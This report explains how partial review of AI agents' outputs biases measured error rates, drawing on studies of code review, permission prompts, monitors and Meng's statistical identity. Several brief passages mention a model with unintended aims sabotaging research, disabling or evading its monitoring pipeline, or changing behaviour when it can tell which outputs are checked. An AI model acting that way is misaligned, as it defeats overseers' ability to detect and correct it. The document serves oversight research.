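# Selection bias in monitoring when only a fraction of AI outputs gets checked

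## How are AI agents' outputs checked, and why only some of them?

Selection bias in the monitoring of AI agents is the gap between a figure computed on the checked outputs and the true figure for all outputs, caused by how people or machines pick what to check. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little help. It writes and runs code, searches files, sends messages and chooses its next step based on the results. Companies now run so many agents that people read only a small part of their output. Every statement about how often agents fail, or how many failures a safeguard catches, is based on that small part.

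An output is one unit of an agent's work that somebody could check, such as a code change, a single action or a whole session. A fault is anything the check is meant to find, from an honest mistake to deliberate cheating. Fault rates measured in different units are not comparable. For example, if an agent takes fifty actions in one session and one of them is faulty, the fault rate is 2% per action but 100% per session.

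### From the agent's action to a human verdict

The person who set the task has the first chance to check the agent's work. Many agents ask for permission before certain steps, and the user can usually interrupt. These chances to check become rarer as agents work for longer at a stretch. Anthropic measured the length of turns in its coding agent, Claude Code, where a turn is the work that follows a user's message. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45.

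Some developers also run a monitor, an automated system (usually another AI model) that reads outputs and flags some of them for human review. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how this works for agents that AI companies use in their own research and model training. The companies worry that a model with unintended aims could use its access to this work for sabotage. The monitor reads transcripts, which are logs of what an agent did, and flags suspicious activity. Human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is a cause for concern and decide how to respond. This monitoring is offline, meaning it happens after the agent has acted, so a flag can lead to a repair or an investigation but cannot stop the action.

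Outputs may pass through another filter between the monitor and the reviewer. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes one lab where the monitor can read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. A second stage then filters, sorts and summarises what the monitor has flagged, and a small team reviews some tens of cases a week. The pipeline does not cover everything, and the monitored model could disable or evade it. An output can therefore miss human review because the monitor never received it, the monitor did not flag it, the second stage filtered it out, or the team ran out of time.

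In ordinary software work, a colleague normally reads a programmer's proposed change before it enters the codebase. Here too, automation now decides which changes a person sees. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores each change for risk, has a language model review it, runs further automated checks and then merges the changes that pass. Riskier changes go to human reviewers. The system has merged more than 331,000 changes. For some purely mechanical edits, Meta skips even the automated review of each change because engineers have already approved the transformation that generates them.

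A few cases get a full investigation, a slow process in which people reconstruct what an agent did and why. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examined how OpenAI's agents behaved in a 2026 hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The material came to roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), two planned days on site grew to six, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000 in model usage fees.

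### Why people cannot read everything

Code review used to keep pace with code writing. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, attributes this to experienced engineers, who happened to review changes faster than junior engineers could write them. Agents now write changes faster than engineers can review them. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer aimed to double each engineer's output with AI. By April 2026, the volume of proposed code changes was 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the pool of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

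Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar review bottleneck in data from 718 firms, which suggests the problem isn't limited to one company with generous AI budgets. Coding agents increased the number of lines written by 30%, but finished work did not increase by a statistically significant amount. They attribute the shortfall to review, because reviewers took longer and sent more changes back for revision.

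The disproportion is much larger inside the AI companies. By August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour worked by employees, and *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical staff would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. The company's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). One or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. If each review took only ten minutes, the flagged transcripts would occupy more than 400 people full time, and the full set would occupy more than 200,000.

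More money would not remove every obstacle to checking, because a reviewer must also understand the work. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole system in a large codebase. The evidence needed for a sound judgment may therefore be missing unless another part of the system has recorded it. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). The survey's sponsor sells automated code review and has an interest in that answer, but the difficulty is plausible.

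Privacy also limits which outputs can be checked. Customers' sessions can contain trade secrets and personal data, which a developer cannot simply give to its staff to read. Anthropic used a privacy-preserving analysis to study about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people. Such an analysis can show broad patterns of use, but it withholds details that a reviewer may need to decide whether a particular session contains a fault.

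Machines can read far more than people can. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts in one search of its own records and flagged 9.2 million for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Whether a machine can also judge what it reads reliably depends on the task. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) separates tasks with a known answer, which a program can grade, from open-ended tasks, which often need a person to grade them reliably. Much of what agents do at work is open-ended. A monitor can score all of these outputs, but someone still has to find out how often the scores are wrong.

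### The basic measures in a worked example

Suppose that an agent makes 10,000 code changes in a month and that 300 of them are faulty. The 8,000 routine changes include 80 of the faulty ones, and the 2,000 complex changes include the other 220. A monitor reads all 10,000 changes and flags 400, of which 180 are faulty. The table divides the 10,000 changes by complexity and, separately, by whether the monitor flagged them.

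| Group | Changes | Faulty | Sound | Share faulty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Routine | 8,000 | 80 | 7,920 | 1% |
| Complex | 2,000 | 220 | 1,780 | 11% |
| Flagged | 400 | 180 | 220 | 45% |
| Not flagged | 9,600 | 120 | 9,480 | 1.25% |
| All changes | 10,000 | 300 | 9,700 | 3% |

The error rate is the share of all outputs, checked or not, that contain a fault (300 out of 10,000, or 3%). The monitor's catch rate, which statisticians call sensitivity or recall, is the share of all faults that it detects (180 out of 300, or 60%). Its precision is the share of flagged outputs that contain a fault (180 out of 400, or 45%). People easily confuse precision with the catch rate, which has the same numerator. An engineer who has just received a flag wants to know the precision, while someone deciding whether to rely on the monitor needs the catch rate.

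In practice, a company can't fill in the whole table. It can count its changes, sort them into routine and complex, and count the flags, so it knows the first column. If reviewers check every flagged change and judge each one correctly, the company also learns the rest of the "Flagged" row, and with it the precision. It does not learn that the other 9,600 changes contain 120 faults, so it can't calculate the error rate or the catch rate. Researchers do sometimes have complete tables. Kawano and colleagues tested their methods on two datasets that recorded the outcome for every unit, one of them real agent traffic graded by humans, so they could compare each estimate with the truth. A company that could grade all of its own daily traffic this way would not need estimates.

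The reviewed sample consists of the outputs that a person or a trusted procedure has examined closely enough to give a verdict. It excludes changes that a colleague approved without reading. It also excludes changes that only the monitor has scored, unless the company has good grounds to treat the monitor's score as a verdict.

The conclusions the company can draw about unreviewed outputs depend on how it selected the reviewed ones. An output's inclusion probability is the chance, fixed before the draw, that it will be reviewed. If the company draws 400 of the 10,000 changes at random, each change has an inclusion probability of 4%. If it instead draws 200 routine and 200 complex changes at random, each routine change has a 2.5% chance and each complex change a 10% chance. The company knows both figures, so it can adjust for the difference in its calculations. Both methods produce a probability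 sample, in which every output has a known inclusion probability above zero.

The 400 flagged changes are not a probability sample, because a change without a flag had no chance of review. The cases that reach a reviewer in a working company usually aren't a probability sample either. As Kawano and colleagues note, cases often reach review because of a complaint, a flag or a reviewer's attention, and nobody knows how likely a given user was to complain. Outputs that a monitoring pipeline does not cover have an inclusion probability of zero, however carefully reviewers check the others.

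### Measuring faults, finding them and deterring them

People check agents' work for at least three purposes: to measure how often faults occur, to find and fix them, and to deter them. A sample that suits one purpose can be nearly useless for another.

Measuring the error rate requires a probability sample. Suppose 3% of changes are faulty and the company reviews 400 a month, chosen at random. On average the reviewers will find 12 faults, which gives the true rate of 3%, although any single sample may give a somewhat higher or lower figure. This is an inefficient way to find faults, since about 388 of the 400 reviews turn up nothing, but those reviews provide the evidence that most of the unreviewed changes are sound too. Measurement can also be done later, since an error rate for October is still useful in November.

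A team that wants to find and fix faults should look where faults are likely. If the same 400 reviews all go to flagged changes, they turn up 180 faults, fifteen times as many as the average random draw. Adams and colleagues give an example from Meta, where the risk score might flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause incidents in production. Speed matters more here than in measurement, because a fault keeps doing damage until somebody repairs it. However, targeted reviews do not describe the agent's work as a whole. The 45% error rate among the flagged changes is fifteen times the rate across all changes.

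Checks deter poor work only when people expect them. Adams and colleagues describe this as one function of code review at Meta: authors keep to high standards because they know that colleagues will examine their changes. The deterrent effect depends on how likely authors think a review is while they are doing the work, and on what happens if the review finds a problem. A secret audit can find and measure faults, but it deters nobody. If reviewers announce that they will check only complex changes, authors may take more care with those but not with routine ones. When an agent does the work, the expectation of a check may influence the engineer who submits its code under their own name. It could also influence the agent, if the agent can tell which of its outputs somebody will check and adjusts its behaviour accordingly.

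## Which outputs do people look at, and how closely?

People find a fault only if somebody opens the output that contains it and reads closely enough to notice. The chance of finding it is the chance that somebody opens the output times the chance that they notice the fault after opening it. If people open half of an agent's faulty code changes and notice the fault in a fifth of those, they find one fault in ten. Choosing outputs at random affects only which ones get opened, so a reviewer's verdict is still unreliable if they only glance at the output.

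### Which outputs get opened

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often people are involved in the work of agents built by its customers. Anthropic used its model Claude to classify whether a human was involved in individual tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or editing a file. Some human involvement appeared in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. Both percentages are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, but customers may also review finished work in places that Anthropic can't observe. If complex tasks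 also contain more faults, as in the worked example above, then people are less involved in the work that is more likely to be faulty.

In Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Users who have completed about 750 sessions do so over 40% of the time. Yet experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, in which people stop approving each step and intervene when something needs correcting.

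That is plausible, but the data are not enough to confirm it. Anthropic counted interruptions but did not establish which turns contained faults, so users may or may not have interrupted the turns that needed attention. It is also unknown whether they were watching during the other 91% of turns. Many interruptions had little to do with faults. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in about 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to continue alone in 7%. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more input. Since Claude Code at the time asked for approval by default, part of the rise in automatic approval may be due to people changing that setting.

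An agent partly determines when a person looks at its work, because it can stop to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions draw attention to the points where the agent is unsure, but they don't help people catch mistakes the agent hasn't noticed.

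Public code repositories also show which outputs people look at, because they record who commented on each proposed change. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, and a human took part in reviewing only 16%. In repositories that contained both agent-written and human-written changes, humans took part in reviewing similar shares of each (30% and 31%), so the low overall rate doesn't show that people neglect agents' work in particular. Their comments differed more. About a quarter of the human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix an error, compared with under 2% on human-written changes.

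Whether people review a change also depends on its type. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, traced the histories of 2,860 public repositories. Among projects that merged some changes without human review, 69% of agent-written changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% of refactorings (which reorganise code without altering what it does) and 25% of bug fixes. For human-written changes, the unreviewed share was between 8% and 14% for every type. Agarwal and colleagues infer that projects choose which agent-written changes to read by how risky they seem. That is a sensible use of limited time, but a broken test can seem harmless while hiding faults in the code it is supposed to check.

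Review also became more common in their data. The share of merged agent-written changes that no human reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the rate for human-written changes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review became rarer over a similar period. The disagreement may partly come from what counts as review. In 40% of agent-written changes, the only human in the discussion was the person who had set the agent to work, while in 22% of human-written changes it was the author. Independent review has become more common if the person who set the agent to work counts as an independent reader of its code, but if the agent is just a tool, that person is reviewing their own work.

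Code reviewers say they choose what to read by familiarity and reputation. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers say they review only certain areas of the code and use the author's name as a guide. One looks at a particular colleague's changes because that colleague usually works on critical parts. Others want AI reviewers to go through several rounds with the agent before a human sees anything. People would then read only code that an AI reviewer had already passed.

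These habits can bias the sample in different directions. Reviewers give bug fixes more attention than tests, which may steer them towards riskier work, but people are less involved in complex agent tasks than in simple ones. So a company can't assume that its reviewers have seen the worst cases and that the rest must be better.

### How closely people read what they open

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which ask whether the agent may run a command, but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) treats this contrast as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex. The contrast is weak evidence on its own, because most commands are safe and an attentive reader would also approve nearly all of them. People may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Measuring attention requires knowing which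 commands were dangerous.

Anthropic ran a controlled study of whether people refuse a clearly dangerous command when an AI agent asks for permission to run it. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that it was a coding study. They worked with the agent in a test environment, and partway through each session the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands it allowed, so 110 got past both.

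The testers in this study may have been careless because none of their own code was at stake, or more careful than usual because they knew somebody was evaluating them. Anthropic does not report whether the dangerous command appeared at random. If it did not, the testers who met it after 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for instance by working faster. Anthropic also had an interest in humans doing poorly, because it published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, concedes that switching to the automated check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The 13.6% is best read as a figure for people clicking through routine prompts. Still, the study shows how little an approval can mean, since a log does not distinguish a careful approval from a reflexive click.

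Careless reading also affects which outputs people look at later, because many users dismiss a prompt by telling the agent not to ask again. In a 16-person study reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 said they read permission prompts carefully, while 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to make the prompts go away. At Anthropic's last count, 62% of users had switched off all prompts at some point or had chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on software practitioners' accounts of their permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to keep working rather than from growing trust.

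A tester who reads a short command can see the danger, but longer records of an agent's work are harder to judge, even for people who try. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who checked the work of a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had guessed a child's ticket price that it couldn't find. Three participants noticed the guess, but none of them reached the right answer.

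In the second study, participants judged an agent's finished answers using different summaries of its work. When the answer was wrong, they reached the correct verdict 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is rough. Judging by their explanations, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable and similar to how they might have done the task themselves.

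The third study tested an improved display built around that list. Accuracy was almost unchanged, at 77% compared with 73% for the ordinary display. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. These numbers are uncertain because the study had so few participants. Besides choosing which outputs to open, people choose what to check within each one. Many participants verified the parts that were easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

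Spending more time on an output does not guarantee a better verdict. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation bias*, 2025) studied people judging a model's answers to questions outside their expertise, knowing that the model was usually but not always right. In one experiment, participants could research the answers online, and afterwards they became more confident in the model's answers even when these were wrong. A likely reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. In another experiment, participants who first read arguments for both possible answers did better on questions the model had got wrong, but not overall.

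Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. They suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. People who do this score higher, but they detect none of the model's errors on questions they can't answer. In a review log, those accepted answers would look like independent confirmation. The experiments used a version of GPT-4 from 2023. Better models are likely to make the problem worse, since there will be fewer questions on which a reviewer knows more than the model.

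An expert who checks only the result may still miss a fault. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), describe a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on the kind of work it does. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The correct method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but the agent used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The researchers found the fault only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

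The same laboratory worried about an error that can arise when an agent moves data between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one. Every label shifts by one video frame, but the code runs normally and the graph looks right. A reviewer who inspects the graph and one who traces the data could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same output. An error rate is hard to interpret without a description of what the reviewers did.

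*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which humans went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds may mean that reviewers looked more closely at the AI-generated code, or that it had more problems to fix. The figure covers only changes that somebody had chosen to review.

### How trust reduces checking

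How long a reviewer spends on an output should depend on how likely a fault seems. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, turns this into a simple model. Suppose that a draft contains at most one fault that matters, and that a reviewer who looks for it needs *k* minutes on average to find it. After *t* minutes of checking, the chance of having found it is

1 − e^(−*t*/*k*).

The first minutes are therefore the most productive. A fault costs *R* minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and a larger number, *c*, if it slips through and causes trouble later. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute of expected trouble. This gives a threshold of *k*/(*c* − *R*). If the reviewer believes that the error rate is below the threshold, the best choice is not to check at all. If the believed rate *b* is above it, the best checking time is

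*t* = *k* × ln(*b* ÷ threshold).

Lijo's example assumes that finding a fault takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10, and dealing with one that slips through takes 600, which puts the threshold at about 0.85%. The table applies the model to 1,000 drafts with a true error rate of 10%. Only the reviewer's belief about that rate changes from row to row.

| Believed error rate | Minutes of checking per draft | Faults found | Faults missed |
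|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 12.3 | 92 | 8 |
| 3% | 6.3 | 72 | 28 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15 | 85 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The reviewer who believes in a 1% error rate saves about 12 minutes per draft compared with one who knows the true rate, but loses 33.5 minutes per draft once the missed faults are counted. These figures depend on the assumed search formula. Lijo shows more generally that a reviewer who underestimates the error rate never checks more, and never misses fewer faults, than one who knows it, regardless of how the chance of finding a fault grows with time.

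Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, a Claude model that checked short financial briefs containing nine figures each. It could look up the original figures one line at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours lost. Of the 40 briefs, 30% contained a wrong figure. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it caught every wrong figure. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, checked nothing in 29 of the 40, and passed nine briefs that contained a wrong figure.

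Across all versions of this test, the reviewer corrected a wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, so every miss came from not looking. A warning to treat the stated error rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing. This was a small experiment on one model, with planted errors and with the costs written into its instructions, so its results don't directly apply to people. It does show that giving review to a machine doesn't necessarily make attention less dependent on prior belief.

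Too much trust can also keep reviewers from discovering their mistake. In the table, the reviewer who believes that 1% of drafts are faulty finds 15 faults in 1,000 drafts. That is 1.5%, which seems to support the belief, although the true rate is 10%. If the belief were right, such brief checks would find only one or two faults, but a reviewer can recognise that 15 is too many only by knowing how few faults a quick look catches. The reviewer who believes the rate is 0.5% finds no faults, and would find none even if every draft were faulty.

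The decline among Anthropic's testers may have a similar cause. After 50 harmless prompts, a person has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless, and the study can't separate this learning from fatigue. Passi and Singh similarly argue that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because long runs of good work make people complacent.

Faults that cause visible trouble can break the cycle. A team can learn from a crash or a customer's complaint that its reviewers missed something, if somebody traces the trouble back to the agent's work. A fault like the one in the fruit fly analysis causes no visible trouble, because the number it produces is right. But the agent may use the same shortcut on the next set of flies, where one animal might not resemble the group.

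## How far can the checked outputs misstate the error rate?

Suppose the company in the worked example reviews 1,000 of its 10,000 changes, 900 of them routine and 100 complex. Routine changes are faulty 1% of the time and complex ones 11%, so on average the reviewers find 9 + 11 = 20 faults. They would estimate an error rate of 2%, when the true rate is 3%. Even though they judged every change they reviewed correctly, their estimate is too low because complex changes make up a fifth of the agent's work but only a tenth of the sample.

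Reviewers who prefer difficult work overstate the error rate instead. If they read 500 changes of each type, they find 5 + 55 = 60 faults, or 6%, which is twice the true rate. Even if reviewers pick at random within each type, the mix of types can move the measured rate anywhere from 1% (only routine changes) to 11% (only complex ones). Picking changes that look suspicious can distort the rate further, since 45% of the flagged changes are faulty.

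Public records of failures are an extreme case, because almost nothing enters them unless something went wrong. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) catalogues publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, with 434 records for browser agents and 186 for coding agents. This difference does not necessarily mean that browser agents fail more often, because the counts depend on who publishes, and a single research site supplied the largest block of records. The registry gives no failure rates, since people seldom report safeguards that worked.

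Even the direction of the bias can be unclear. For *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), a reviewer checked the labels that automatic detectors had given to 90 records of agents' work. The reviewer chose the records partly by the detectors' flags, which probably brought in many difficult ones and so lowered the agreement between human and machine. But the reviewer could also see the automatic labels, and confirmed all of a record's labels in one step for 67 of the records, which probably raised agreement. Nobody can tell from the agreement figures which effect was larger.

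### How a small correlation becomes a large error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error of a sample average. To apply it here, give each change two numbers. *R* is 1 if somebody reviewed the change and 0 otherwise, and *Y* is 1 if the change is faulty and 0 if it is sound. The share of all changes that were reviewed, *f*, is the average of *R*, and the true error rate is the average of *Y*. The measured rate is the average of *R* × *Y* over all changes, divided by *f*. Subtracting the true rate gives

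measured rate − true rate = (average of *R* × *Y* − average of *R* × average of *Y*) ÷ *f*.

With 900 routine and 100 complex reviews, the average of *R* × *Y* is 20 ÷ 10,000 = 0.002, and the product of the two averages is 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003. The difference is −0.001. Dividing by 0.1 gives −0.01, so the measured rate is one percentage point too low.

The expression in brackets is the covariance of *R* and *Y*, which equals their correlation, *ρ*, times their two standard deviations. The standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Substituting this gives Meng's identity:

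measured rate − true rate = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*.

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of *Y*, which is √(0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 0.171 for an error rate of 3%. The square root in the middle is 3 when the company reviews a tenth of its changes, so the correlation must be about −0.02. The identity is pure algebra, so it holds for any sample, random or not, as long as the verdicts are correct.

The correlation of −0.02 reflects a considerable difference in how often faulty and sound changes were reviewed. The reviewers opened 20 of the 300 faulty changes (6.7%) and 980 of the 9,700 sound ones (10.1%), so a sound change was one and a half times as likely to be reviewed. The correlation can't get very far below zero when faults are rare. It would be only about −0.06 even if the 1,000 reviewed changes contained no faults. Meng makes a similar point about polls. If 1% of voters respond, a gap of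 0.1 percentage points between the response rates of two candidates' supporters is not small, because it is a tenth of the overall rate.

A more intuitive measure of the damage is the effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen reviews that would typically be as far off as the actual ones. The squared error of a random sample of *n* changes averages about *σ*²/*n*. Setting this equal to the squared error in Meng's identity gives

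effective sample size ≈ *f*/(1 − *f*) × 1/*ρ*².

For the 1,000 reviews this comes to about 290, or 280 after adjusting for the company having only 10,000 changes. The table gives the results for different mixes of 1,000 reviews, assuming each type contains exactly its expected number of faults.

| Routine reviewed | Complex reviewed | Measured error rate | Correlation | Worth this many random reviews |
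|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 900 | 100 | 2% | −0.02 | 280 |
| 700 | 300 | 4% | 0.02 | 280 |
| 500 | 500 | 6% | 0.06 | 32 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 11% | 0.16 | 5 |

As an estimate of the overall error rate, the 400 flagged changes are worth less than one random review.

Suppose the company grows to a million changes and reviews 100,000 of them, with the same 9 to 1 mix. The reviewed share, the correlation and the error of one percentage point all stay the same. The 100,000 reviews are worth about 290 random ones, hardly more than the original 1,000 were worth.

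Random sampling avoids this problem because it keeps the correlation close to zero. With *N* outputs, the correlation is typically about 1/√*N* in size, which is 0.01 for 10,000 changes and 0.001 for a million. A correlation of −0.02 is twice the typical size for the small company and twenty times the typical size for the large one. For the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between intending to vote for Donald Trump and saying so in a large survey. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as answers from 400 people chosen at random.

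The identity cannot correct an error rate by itself, because the correlation can't be calculated from the reviewed sample alone, where every output has *R* = 1. Pollsters can calculate the correlation after an election, when they know the result. Meng suggests using values from similar past cases to see how wrong a new figure might be. For example, if the company measures 2% on a tenth of its changes and believes the correlation lies between −0.02 and 0.02, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.3% to 3%.

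### Why more reviews make a wrong figure look certain

A confidence interval is meant to show how far an estimate might be from the truth. The usual formula assumes a random sample and accounts only for chance variation, which shrinks as the sample grows. With 20 faults in 1,000 reviews, the 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 2.9% and just misses the true 3%. With 2,000 faults in 100,000 reviews, it runs from 1.91% to 2.09%. The estimate is equally wrong in both cases, but the larger sample makes it look more precise. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

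*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compares survey estimates of COVID-19 vaccination with later official counts. A survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 it overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points, with a margin of error too small to see on a graph. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, gave estimates whose margins of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. In April, a week of Facebook responses estimated the national rate about as accurately as a random sample of fewer than 10 people would have. This was partly because the survey had too few people without a college degree, even after weighting, and they were less likely to be vaccinated.

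Kawano and colleagues showed the same effect with ratings of AI systems. They used PRISM, one of their two fully graded datasets, in which 1,500 people compared responses from different language models and rated each one from 1 to 100, giving 68,371 ratings. They then drew samples in which responses that participants had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as those they had chosen, as might happen when a company hears mostly from dissatisfied users. Chosen responses had an average rating of 81.7 and rejected ones averaged 54.1, so the samples made the models look worse than they were.

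When Kawano and colleagues sampled 5% of the responses, the correlation between being sampled and the rating had a magnitude of only 0.029. By Meng's formula, the roughly 3,400 sampled ratings would estimate the overall average about as accurately as 60 random ones. They also estimated averages for 63 combinations of model and conversation type, repeating the exercise 100 times. As they sampled more responses, the bias persisted and the share of 95% intervals that contained the true average fell far below 95%.

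Checking more outputs doesn't reduce the bias if the larger sample is drawn in the same way, because it has the same mix. If the company doubles its reviews to 1,800 routine and 200 complex changes, it finds 40 faults in 2,000, which is again 2%. The bias shrinks only when reviewers begin to run out of the outputs they prefer and have to read the others.

Kawano and colleagues also tried prediction-powered inference, which scores every output with an AI model and uses the human ratings to correct the scores. It did not remove the bias, because the ratings used for the correction came from the same skewed sample. The researchers created this skew themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how skewed real reviews are. But they set it to produce a bias typical of online panels that people join by choice, so it is not an extreme case.

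A biased error rate might still be useful for following changes over time. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) argued this in *Big data, big problems*, a reply to an earlier version of the vaccine paper. They helped run the Facebook survey and had designed it to detect trends, which remain visible if the bias stays constant. They also calculated that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as their survey did in late March. So a dataset that is nearly worthless for one question can still be useful for another. However, according to Bradley and colleagues, the survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so it exaggerated how fast vaccination was spreading.

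If the share of complex changes among the 1,000 reviews of an agent's work rises from 10% to 20%, the measured error rate rises from 2% to 3%. A manager might conclude that the agent has become 50% worse, when reviewers have only started checking more of its complex changes.

### When reviewers miss faults in what they open

Meng's identity assumes correct verdicts, but reviewers often miss faults in the outputs they read. If the company reviews 1,000 randomly chosen changes, they will contain about 30 faults. A reviewer who catches half of them reports about 15, so the measured rate is 1.5% instead of 3%, and reviewing more changes with the same accuracy would not correct it.

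Reviewers can also report faults that aren't there. Statisticians call the share of sound outputs that a reviewer correctly passes the specificity. If *p* is the true error rate in the reviewed sample, then

measured rate = catch rate × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*).

Sound outputs usually far outnumber faulty ones, so even a few false alarms can distort the measured error rate. Suppose a reviewer catches half the faulty outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. The measured rate is too low if the true rate is above about 2%, and too high if it is below that. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) describes the same pattern for AI models that label online content.

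The errors from missed faults and biased selection can add up or cancel out. If the true error rate is 3%, a reviewer who catches half the faults and reads 900 routine and 100 complex changes reports 1%. If the same reviewer reads 500 of each, the reported rate is 3%, because the two errors cancel. *Statistical Paradoxes in Coronavirus Case-Counts* (Dempsey, 2020) extends Meng's identity to imperfect tests and finds that the combination can magnify, reduce or reverse the error. The paper applies this to about 96,000 coronavirus tests from Indiana. If infected people were one and a half times as likely to get tested, those tests gave an estimate as accurate as one from about 168 random, error-free tests.

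If the catch rate and specificity are known, solving the equation for *p* undoes the effect of wrong verdicts. The result is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

*p* = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (catch rate + specificity − 1).

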